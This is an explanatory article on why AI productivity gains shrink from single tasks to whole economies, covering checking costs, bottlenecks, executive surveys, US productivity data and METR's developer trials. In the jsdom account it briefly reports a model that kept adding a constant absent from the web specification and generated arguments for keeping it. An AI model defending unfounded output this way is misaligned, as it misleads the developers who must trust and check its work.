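# Why promised productivity gains from AI often fail to appear in high-stakes work

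## How a time saving becomes a productivity gain, or does not

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise it by doing part of a person's work or by helping the person work faster. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers have bought AI tools largely in the hope of such gains. In randomized trials, where chance decides who gets the tool, people who write texts, program or answer customers have often become 15% to 50% more productive. But when researchers look at whole jobs, firms or countries, they tend to find gains of a few per cent, or none that they can detect.

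The difference matters most in high-stakes work, where errors are rare, costly and often noticed late. Examples are reading mammograms, monitoring a company's network for intruders and inspecting cars before they leave the plant. Reliability is part of the output in such work, so a radiologist who reads twice as many scans but misses a larger share of the cancers is not twice as productive. Late discovery makes reliability harder to maintain, because people learn little from mistakes they do not see. The theoretical paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of checking work rises with the time before an error shows up, and that human checking limits the use of AI more than the price of automation does.

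### Four levels at which a gain can appear

A task is one identifiable piece of work, such as drafting a report. Most of the large figures for time saved by AI are for single tasks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a review of how researchers measure the time AI saves, lists an experiment in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a set exercise in 56% less time.

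An AI tool helps with only some of the tasks in a job. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should suit well, including accounting, software development and teaching. Users estimated that they saved 2.8% of their work hours on average, although trials in some of the same occupations often show gains above 15%. The gap is partly because the typical user opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and even on those days saved 6% to 7% of their working time.

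An organization's productivity gain is the extra it delivers, treats or sells, and time saved by individuals can fail to produce one. The company Faros AI collected logs from more than 10,000 software developers in 1,255 teams and found that the developers wrote more code but their companies delivered software no faster. The gain shrinks further across a whole economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that firms can profitably automate about 4.6% of tasks, and from this he derives a productivity gain of well under 1% over a decade. *No Last Mile* (2026), a theory of the market for human-made training data, also argues that gains on well-defined tasks that suit AI need not produce equally large aggregate gains. At each step from individual to organization to economy, the gain is multiplied by a share that the study of the previous level did not measure.

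### From minutes saved to output

One line of arithmetic covers the way from the task to the output of a job:

**output gain ≈ k × s × (g − v − r)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| s | the task's share of working time | 0.30 |
| g | share of the task's time the tool saves, before any checking | 0.50 |
| v | share of the task's old time that goes on checking the tool's work | 0.20 |
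| r | share lost later to repairing errors that slipped through | 0.10 |
| k | part of the freed time that turns into useful work | 0.5 |

A worker might spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week (30%) writing reports. If an AI tool halves the drafting time, it frees 6 hours. Checking the drafts takes 2.4 of those hours, and fixing errors found later takes another 1.2. That leaves 2.4 hours, or 20% of the original 12. If half of that time goes to useful work, the worker gains 1.2 hours a week, or 3% (0.5 × 0.30 × 0.20), even though the seller can truthfully advertise a 50% cut in drafting time.

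The two subtractions strongly affect the result. If checking took 40% of the old task time instead of 20%, the gain would be zero, and if it took any longer, the tool would slow the work down. The factor k applies only to savings, because people do not use every freed minute, but a worker who falls behind has to make up all the lost time.

How much checking is enough depends on how long a missed error takes to undo. Lijo calculates this with a model from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and undoing a missed one takes ten hours, then checking saves time overall when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, which is 5 ÷ (600 − 10). With a tool that makes errors in 10% of its drafts, the best checking time is about 12 minutes a draft. If a missed error takes 100 hours to undo,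 the threshold falls to about 0.08% and the best checking time doubles to 24 minutes. A tool with a tenth of the errors saves the checker 11.5 minutes a draft in both cases, which removes nearly all the checking when a missed error takes ten hours to undo but only about half when it takes 100.

The user also cannot assume that the error rate is low. To be 95% confident that a tool errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, someone must check 352 drafts and find no errors. The stricter threshold requires checking about 3,600.

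The analysis so far assumes an ideal checker. Lijo has tested the model only on AI reviewers, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the model, a worker who thinks the tool is ten times more reliable than it is looks about 12 minutes faster per draft, but loses the organization 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted.

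That loss rarely shows in the figures of the team that caused it. Someone else finds the error, perhaps months later, and another department pays for the repair or a patient is harmed. Lijo therefore proposes that anyone who reports a time saving should also report how large the loss from each error would have to be to cancel it. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. This break-even figure can be far lower. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a problem just beyond the ability of OpenAI's model GPT-4. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of their answers were correct. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% of their answers were correct. By Lijo's calculation, GPT-4 produced a net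 gain only if a client could undo each extra wrong answer with the equivalent of less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

Researchers know least about k. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea. Recent users of generative AI reported a 3.8% cut in working time, but the correlation between the time a worker saved and the change in that worker's output was almost zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the saving as leisure on the job. By contrast, 80% of users in the Danish survey said they moved the time to other tasks, and fewer than 10% used it for breaks. We can't determine k from either survey. The Korean workers estimated both their time and their output, and errors in those estimates could hide a real correlation. The Danish workers reported how they used the time, not how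 much they produced with it. Interviewees in the UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) said they used the time saved by Microsoft's office assistant for policy work, training sessions and, in some cases, a walk at lunch. The value of 0.5 in the example is a placeholder.

Over time, people who stop doing a task may also lose the skill to check it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that when this happens, more assistance can lower output.

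### The ceiling and the bottleneck

Even if checking and repair took no time and every freed minute went into work, the task's share of the day would cap the gain. If a tool eliminated the 12 hours of report-writing, the old week's output would take 28 hours instead of 40, and output per hour would rise by 40 ÷ 28 − 1, or about 43%. (The formula above gives only 30% because it leaves out the worker's faster pace during the freed hours. The difference is trivial for small gains.) Doubling the speed of the task would raise output per hour by at most 18%, and a tenfold speed-up by at most 37%.

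Amdahl's law, which comes from Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about running programs on many processors, limits the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work speeds up without limit, the whole speeds up by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to AI and counts the human work of specifying, checking and correcting as the part that does not speed up. Small errors make that part hard to shrink. If each step of a 100-step job succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36.6% of the time, so someone has to keep checking the work.

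A worker can seem to exceed the ceiling on productivity gains by doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up. For this reason, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, separated "speed" from "value" in its survey of 349 technical workers. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in far less time than it would take by hand, but the dashboard may be worth very little if the researcher would not have built it without AI.

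The limit on productivity gains can be much tighter when work passes between people than within one person's day. A water company might have one crew that finds 20 leaks a week and another that repairs 10. If new software doubles the first crew's pace to 40, the company still repairs 10 leaks a week, and its backlog of known leaks grows by 30 a week instead of 10. Output equals the smaller of the two rates, so speeding up the faster crew adds nothing. Economists call this a Leontief structure, and the slower stage is commonly called a bottleneck.

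The company could use the longer list to fix the worst leaks first, or it could retrain some finders as menders. Someone in charge of both crews would have to decide on either change, and retraining takes months. Such delays are behind the idea of a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls or dips while firms reorganize around a new technology, then rises.

When work has many stages, their order also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a series of dependent steps in which neighbouring AI steps can run together as one block. Two firms with the same number of steps that suit AI can therefore gain different amounts, depending on whether those steps are next to each other. High-stakes work is likely to gain less from this, since a person often has to sign off between steps.

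### What each kind of evidence can establish

A vendor benchmark tests an AI system outside anyone's normal work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) had models attempt 220 professional tasks, and the company announced that they could finish such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure counts only the model's running time. When an expert reviews every draft and redoes the failures, *GDPval* estimates that working with GPT-5 is 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Review alone took 109 minutes, against 404 for an expert to do the whole task, so Lijo estimates that this way of working could be at most about 3.6 times faster. Such a benchmark is good evidence of what a model can do, but its time savings are scenarios, and it provides no evidence about s or k.

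User surveys are cheap and reach thousands of people. In the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges they selected. Surveys can show how people use a tool and whether they like it, but users can feel faster when they are actually slower. The Department for Business and Trade, which piloted the same tool in the same months, got a better estimate by also asking whether users had kept the output and whether they would have done the task without the tool. Accounting for the answers reduced the reported saving on data analysis from 2.0 hours a task to 0.6. When evaluators then watched staff work in Excel, those with Copilot took 25 minutes, compared with 20.5 for those without, and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7. Only 11 people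 took part in the observed sessions, so the results serve only as a warning about self-reports.

Software logs avoid the faulty memory and flattering answers that can distort self-reports. They are the best source on bottlenecks because they record every ticket, alert or code change for everyone. The Faros AI logs, for example, could show that developers were submitting more code without delivering more software. But logs count activity, so an AI tool that writes longer code changes raises the count without adding value. Logs alone also cannot show what would have happened without the tool.

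A simple before-and-after comparison is a poor way to measure the effect of AI, because staffing, demand and management change too. Adding a comparison group improves it a great deal. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official Danish records and followed chatbot users and non-users from before ChatGPT's release to mid-2024. They could rule out average effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 1%. Their later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects above 2% two years after the release. This is strong evidence about pay and hours but weaker evidence about output, since a firm can produce more without paying more or changing anyone's hours.

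Randomized trials come closest to isolating the tool's effect, because random assignment evens out other differences. But they measure the average effect, not how often the tool helped. When Lijo re-analysed a METR trial of experienced programmers, the data were consistent with the tool helping on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. Trials also depend on people's willingness to work without AI, which is declining. In a later trial, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI, which probably made the tools look less useful than they are.

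Another difficulty in high-stakes work is that trials must be large to detect changes in rare errors. A few hundred tasks can reveal a large change in speed, but detecting a doubling of the error rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, at the usual statistical standards, takes roughly 23,000 cases in each group. Most trials of AI at work are far smaller, so they can measure the time saved but miss an increase in errors.

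## What company surveys and national statistics show

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for two decades, yet output per hour was growing only about half as fast as in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists later called this mismatch the Solow paradox.

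Slow US productivity growth lasted until the mid-1990s, when the rate roughly doubled to nearly 3% a year and stayed there for about a decade. Economists traced the jump to two causes of similar size, according to Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Firms had given each worker far more hardware and software, and they had raised total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by extra labour and capital, partly by reorganizing their work around computers. In 2000 the economist Robert Gordon still doubted that computers would match the great inventions of the past, and the boom did fade. Output per hour grew by only 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

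In 2017, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues described AI as a repeat of the productivity paradox. Surveying the people who run firms is one way to check whether that is still true.

### Nearly 6,000 executives

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked the same questions of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used existing panels run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Sydney. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them, which helps to keep out impostors, who can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups.

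Overall, 69% of firms used AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, most often to generate text. But their executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 28% of executives did not use it at all. Someone who doubles their output for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week produces less than 4% more over the week, so such light use could hardly have transformed a firm.

Among the executives surveyed, 89% reported that AI had no effect over the past three years on labour productivity, defined as sales per employee. More than 90% reported no effect on the number of employees. (The abstract of the first version, from February 2026, gave the share reporting no effect as "over 80%"; the March revision raised it.) If every firm without AI answered "no effect", about one in six firms with AI reported any effect on productivity, good or bad. Yotzov and colleagues counted each small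 effect as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%, and calculated an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years.

The same executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% and cutting jobs by 0.7%. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, about 2.3% over the three years, which is roughly how much US output per hour has grown in an average year since 1947 (2.2%). British executives who foresaw job losses expected about two thirds of the losses to come from hiring fewer people. About 3,000 American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

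To assess how far such answers can be trusted, Yotzov and colleagues compared the executives' earlier forecasts with what happened. In one of the national samples, firms that had forecast sales growth 10 percentage points higher than others later recorded growth about 5 points higher. Executives evidently know something about where their own firms are heading. But they may not know how much of their sales AI brought in, and nobody has a record of the same firm without AI to compare with.

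### A smaller survey with larger gains

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed American executives, most of them chief financial officers, in almost the same weeks. The March 2026 version of the paper covers nearly 750 executives, and the May revision covers 734. The median firm had 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026.

The researchers measured productivity gains in two ways. They asked executives how much AI had changed output per worker, which gave the *perceived* gain. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get the *implied* gain. An executive who credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer staff therefore reports an implied gain of 1.5%, regardless of their answer about output per worker.

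The perceived gain for 2025 averaged 1.8%, three times the implied gain of 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected a perceived gain of 3.0% and an implied gain of 1.8%. Implied gains for 2025 were highest in finance, at about 0.8%, and were about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and lower-skilled services.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between perceived and implied gains arises mostly because firms need time to turn faster and better work into sales. In support, they point out that the gain executives perceived for 2025 closely matches the implied gain they expected for 2026 in all four groups of industries. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people gave both answers in one sitting, so a respondent who is simply optimistic about AI would produce the same match. Users of AI also often overestimate the time it saves them, and an executive who relies on their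 accounts will repeat their error. Only a later survey round, with actual revenue for 2026, could show whether the gains were delayed or imagined.

Firms in the survey that had bought AI mainly to develop products or reach customers reported larger implied gains, but those that had bought it mainly to cut labour costs did not. Executives said AI helped most with marketing and product development, and less where a case needs individual judgement and mistakes are expensive, as in tax strategy or advice on mergers.

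### Why the two surveys differ

| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | 734 executives in the US, mostly finance chiefs |
| Period | Past three years | 2025 |
| What they asked about | Sales per employee | Revenue, employment and output per worker, separately |
| Value given to the smallest gain | 2.5% (for "less than 5%") | 3% (for "1 to 5%") |
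| Value given to the largest gain | 7.5% (for "more than 5%") | 15% (for "more than 10%") |
| Average gain so far | 0.29% | 0.6% implied, 1.8% perceived |
| Expected gain | 1.4% over three years | 1.8% implied, 3.0% perceived, for 2026 alone |

The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. Yotzov and colleagues emphasize the share of firms that see no effect, while Baslandze and colleagues emphasize the average effect. If nine firms in ten gain nothing and the tenth gains 3%, then 90% of firms see no effect but the average effect is positive. On the papers' most comparable measures, the gains are 0.29% over three years and 0.6% in one year, respectively. Both are small, though the second is at least twice the first.

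The wording of the survey questions probably explains why the perceived gain is much larger. An accounts department that closes the books two days early has raised its output per worker, and a finance chief may well report that as a productivity gain. But sales per employee do not change unless someone uses the two days to sell more or the firm manages with fewer people. The broader question therefore captures some time savings that the narrower one, based on sales, misses.

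The averages also depend on how the answers were scored. An executive who ticked the top box added twice as much to the average in the American survey as in the four-country one. Baslandze and colleagues also left out "not sure" answers, which raises the average if most of the executives who gave them had seen no effect. But the pattern held when they tried other ways of scoring the answers.

The mix of firms in the sample seems to matter less than one might expect. Baslandze and colleagues drew some of their respondents from a finance executives' association, Nasdaq-listed companies and Duke University's alumni, and finance and technology firms were among the most common. When they reweighted the sample to match the American economy, the implied gain for 2025 stayed at 0.6%. But executives with something to say about AI may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, and reweighting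 cannot correct for that.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary with survey design. The US Census Bureau found 18% of businesses using it in December 2025, a month after 78% of American firms in the four-country survey reported doing so. Yotzov and colleagues gave large employers more weight and included machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles in their list of AI technologies. By late 2026 the Census figure had reached 25.0% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that such measures capture different things, such as building AI or using it, and can lead researchers to different conclusions.

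Neither survey measured output per hour, or any output at all. Executives estimated the effects, and the researchers averaged the estimates.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard avoids this weakness for pay and hours, which it takes from official records. It found effects close to zero for both individual workers and whole workplaces. The workplace result matters because a firm that needed fewer people thanks to chatbots might have kept its existing users on full pay and hours and stopped replacing people who left. A comparison of workplaces should detect that kind of gain, which a comparison of individual workers would have missed.

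The Danish result is closer to the executives' answers than to the large gains reported in trials. Chatbot users thought they saved 2.8% of their hours. If half of a firm's staff used chatbots and turned all of that saved time into output, the firm would produce about 1.4% more. Ordinary swings in demand are often larger than that, so a manager could honestly report no effect.

However, the records stop in 2024, and most employees in the study were using general chatbots for short tasks, so the data can't show what happens when AI agents do longer tasks by themselves.

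### The American figures for 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures productivity by dividing output by hours worked, which does not show how much AI contributed. In the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, as output grew and hours worked stayed flat. The rise within the quarter was about 1.2%, and a full year at that pace would bring 4.9%. Productivity was up 2.4% from a year earlier.

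A single quarter is weak evidence, and the bureau revised this one from a first estimate of 3.6%. Since the end of 2019, U.S. output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year. That is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average since 1947, so growth has returned to its normal rate after a weak decade.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises these figures after publishing them. In March 2026 it lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged. That correction, together with a strong final quarter, raised average productivity growth for the whole cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

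Productivity growth has risen most in the three industries that economists usually count as the heaviest users of AI: information, professional services and finance. Eric Basmajian, who runs the forecasting firm EPB Research, found that their combined output per worker has grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, compared with a trend of 2.2% from 2005 to 2022, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%.

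The three industries produce about a quarter of private output. Productivity growth there sped up by 2.8 percentage points, which adds roughly 0.7 points to national growth. In the rest of the private sector it sped up by 0.5 points, which adds about 0.4. Nearly two thirds of the pickup therefore comes from industries with about 15% of the jobs. The information sector, which includes software publishing, telecoms and data processing, stands out most. Its productivity in the second quarter of 2026 was 13.7% higher than a year earlier, compared with a 2.2% rise for the whole economy, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis calculation reported by Human Resources Director.

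In October 2026, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs reported that US industries outside manufacturing that use more AI in their regular work have weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. Both links are statistically significant, but the economists did not show that AI was the cause. Using a model, they estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, a modest number in a country that employs well over 150 million people.

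### Delayed, small or concentrated

Economists have offered three main explanations for the thin results outside a few industries, and the 2026 figures bear on each of them differently.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a technology such as AI raises productivity only after firms have redesigned processes, retrained staff and built up know-how, and that national accounts mostly fail to record this work as investment. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to rebuild its order handling around new software. Its accounts show 100 people's hours and 95 people's output, so measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the firm now owns a better process. When the five return to normal work and the new process starts to raise output, measured productivity jumps. The figures then overstate the firm's productivity because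 they leave out the asset behind the jump. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would have put US total factor productivity 15.9% above its official level by the end of 2017.

The 1990s are the best argument for the J-curve, the view that productivity gains arrive only after firms have invested in reorganizing. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, is also optimistic: the bank's central forecast is that AI investment will eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy. But the J-curve applies only if firms are investing heavily in reorganization now, and there is little sign of this at the typical firm. Baslandze and colleagues found that small firms planned to spend a median of $357 per employee on AI in 2026 and large ones $258, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. These budgets leave out staff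 time, so the real effort is larger. Still, a firm that has bought some chatbot licences and changed nothing else has no reason to expect the delayed gains that the J-curve predicts.

The national figures don't show a dip either. US productivity growth has gone up since 2019, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve staff, that the recent rise probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They do expect large and lasting effects eventually. The J-curve is hard to test as an explanation because, in its early years, it predicts the same missing gains we would see if the technology did not work. It can be tested only once someone specifies which investments should pay off and by when.

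Daron Acemoglu thinks the gains are small because AI affects few tasks. He uses Hulten's theorem, under which the gain for the whole economy is roughly the affected tasks' share of economic activity multiplied by the average cost saving on them. He puts the share at 4.6% and the average saving at about 14%, and calculates that total factor productivity rises by 0.66% in total over ten years, which he treats as an upper limit.

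Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The bottom of their range is Acemoglu's estimate, and the top comes to about 13% over a decade. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the disagreement to the two papers' input assumptions. Acemoglu's figure for the share of tasks worth handing to AI is the most likely to be out of date, because that share grows as models get cheaper and more capable. Both papers came out in 2024, and Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times more efficient every year.

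A gain as small as Acemoglu's estimate, less than 0.07 percentage points a year, would not be detectable in the 2026 figures. The bureau's March revision alone changed measured growth by three times as much. The industry figures are a stronger challenge to his estimate. The extra growth in Basmajian's three industries has added about 2.5% to private output per worker since the end of 2022. If AI caused more than roughly a quarter of that, the United States has already exceeded the gains Acemoglu allowed for over a decade. The comparison is loose, because output per worker also rises when firms buy more equipment, and Acemoglu's estimate is of TFP, which leaves that out.

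In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. Growth since 2019 has been only 0.8 points higher than in the previous business cycle, so the gain falls short of that estimate even if AI caused all of it. Their estimate was for a decade of adoption, though, and most firms are still near the start.

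The remaining view is that the gains have already arrived, but in few places. Basmajian bases this view on the industry figures, and Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, takes a harsher version of it. Slok finds that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker is rising at the seven largest American technology companies and flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500 index. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that Slok concludes AI has brought no financial payoff outside the technology sector, and that TFP shows no lift from AI once it is adjusted for how intensively firms use their staff and machines.

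The 2026 data are best described as showing productivity gains concentrated in the industries that use the most AI. Those industries also sell it, which makes it hard to tell whether using AI caused the gains. Carollo and colleagues find that the companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. When such a company doubles its subscriptions with the same staff, productivity in the information sector rises whether or not its customers become more productive. An accountant's subscription, for example, counts as the software firm's output even if it saves the accountant no time.

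John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* raises two further objections to crediting AI with the rise in American productivity. First, British, Canadian and European firms can buy the same tools, yet productivity has barely risen in their countries. Second, the American upturn began in 2022, when interest rates went up and technology companies began to lay off staff they had over-hired during the pandemic. Productivity rises when a firm cuts staff and sells as much as before.

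According to calculations by Human Resources Director, the information sector's output rose 35% between the end of 2022 and mid-2026 while its payroll shrank by 10%. Output per job therefore rose by half, with about three quarters of the rise coming from higher output and the rest from the smaller payroll. But the extra output could have come from programmers writing software faster, booming sales of AI services or data centres that need few staff, and industry totals do not distinguish between them.

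Studies of particular uses of AI have found productivity gains. Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (2026) that in March Goldman's analysts found no economy-wide link between the two, but a gain of around 30% in two specific uses. Hatzius expects such gains to spread, with disruption to the labour market along the way. Slok disagrees. He doubts that mainstream companies can turn cheap AI into higher revenue, because he thinks most of what counts as intelligence in business is judgement.

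Among people who do high-stakes work, programmers and security analysts mostly work in or for the three industries where productivity is rising fast. Hospitals, police forces and car plants are outside those industries. In manufacturing, output per hour was 0.1% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

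## Experienced programmers who felt faster than they were

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, yet a randomized trial run for the research group METR in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced ones down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). That result is out of date, because the AI models are several generations old and METR's later data suggest a speedup. The trial is still useful because it both timed the programmers and asked them how much time they thought they had saved. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had done both with the same people and the same measure.

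### The 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. For every job, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers usually recorded their screens and submitted each finished job as a pull request, a proposed change that another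 developer normally reviews before it joins the project. They reported the time they had spent before and after that review.

Earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can inflate. Fixing the tasks before the coin toss avoided that problem.

The trial covered 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

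| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the task | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The measured figure includes a correction. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance those tasks were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted an equation of this form:

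**log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI)**

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. Because the equation uses the logarithm of time, e^b − 1 is the percentage change in time from allowing AI on tasks of equal forecast difficulty. A b of about 0.17 gives the 19% increase.

With so few tasks, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2% to a 39% increase in time. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how large the slowdown was, but much stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because the 20% saving they remembered is far outside that range. They could still tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

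### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and, to a lesser extent, doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%.

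Becker and colleagues then examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of what it generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse on such projects. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors share, such as why a strange-looking piece of code has to stay as it is. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Finally, they were too optimistic about AI, which would have led them to use it on tasks they could have done faster alone.

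The evidence on nine other explanations was mixed or missing. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast task time when they could use AI, so some may have done more than the job required, but those who reported doing so were slowed down less. Some said they overused AI because of the experiment, but they were slowed down about as much as the rest. Some found working with AI less tiring and might have accepted a slower pace in exchange.

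Many critics suspected that the slowdown came from a lack of practice, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down just as much, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. In a reply on programmer Simon Willison's blog, one of the study's authors accepted that some skills may come only after hundreds of hours. The author added that very experienced users might get worse at programming without AI, which would raise the measured speed-up even if the AI were no better.

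Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations, which included cheating, outdated models and a poor choice of statistical method. They found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. They warn that 16 developers are too few to split into reliable subgroups, so the five supported explanations are tentative.

One participant's account fits several of them. This developer is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and did 19 jobs over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI allowed. One of those nine was to write a large batch of similar tests. The developer expected it to take an hour, but it took 4 hours 20 minutes. The AI had plenty of examples in neighbouring folders but did not follow the project's conventions, so the developer kept checking its work and rewriting the prompt. Once the prompt was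 good enough, the AI produced three or four correct tests in a row, then went badly wrong and had to be restarted. In another job, a model repeatedly added a constant that is not in the official web specification, and generated arguments for including it.

One developer said that steering the AI made repetitive work more engaging, like a game, but probably no faster. That may partly explain why the estimates were so far off, since people who judge time by effort or boredom will think they got more done when the work felt easy. Another participant blamed the pauses while the AI worked, when it was tempting to open social media and stay there long after the answer had arrived.

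### The second trial and the developers who stayed away

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools. By then many developers were using coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can edit files and run tests by themselves over many steps. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and younger projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks.

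METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped the developers up by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much.

The problem comes from which developers and tasks entered the trial. Random assignment balances the tasks that developers submit but can't correct for those they hold back. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI halves the time on four and makes no difference to the other six. Doing all ten with AI takes 800 minutes instead of 1,000, a saving of 20%.

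The developer must submit tasks before a coin flip decides whether AI is allowed. Four of the tasks take half as long with AI. For each of these, the developer has an even chance of having to spend an extra 50 minutes on tedious work, and so might leave two of them out. The remaining eight tasks take 700 minutes with AI and 800 without, so the trial measures a saving of 12.5%. If the developer leaves out all four, the trial measures no saving. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

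Developers did hold tasks back this way. One told METR they avoided jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The practice had probably begun by the 2025 trial, since one participant later admitted to not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

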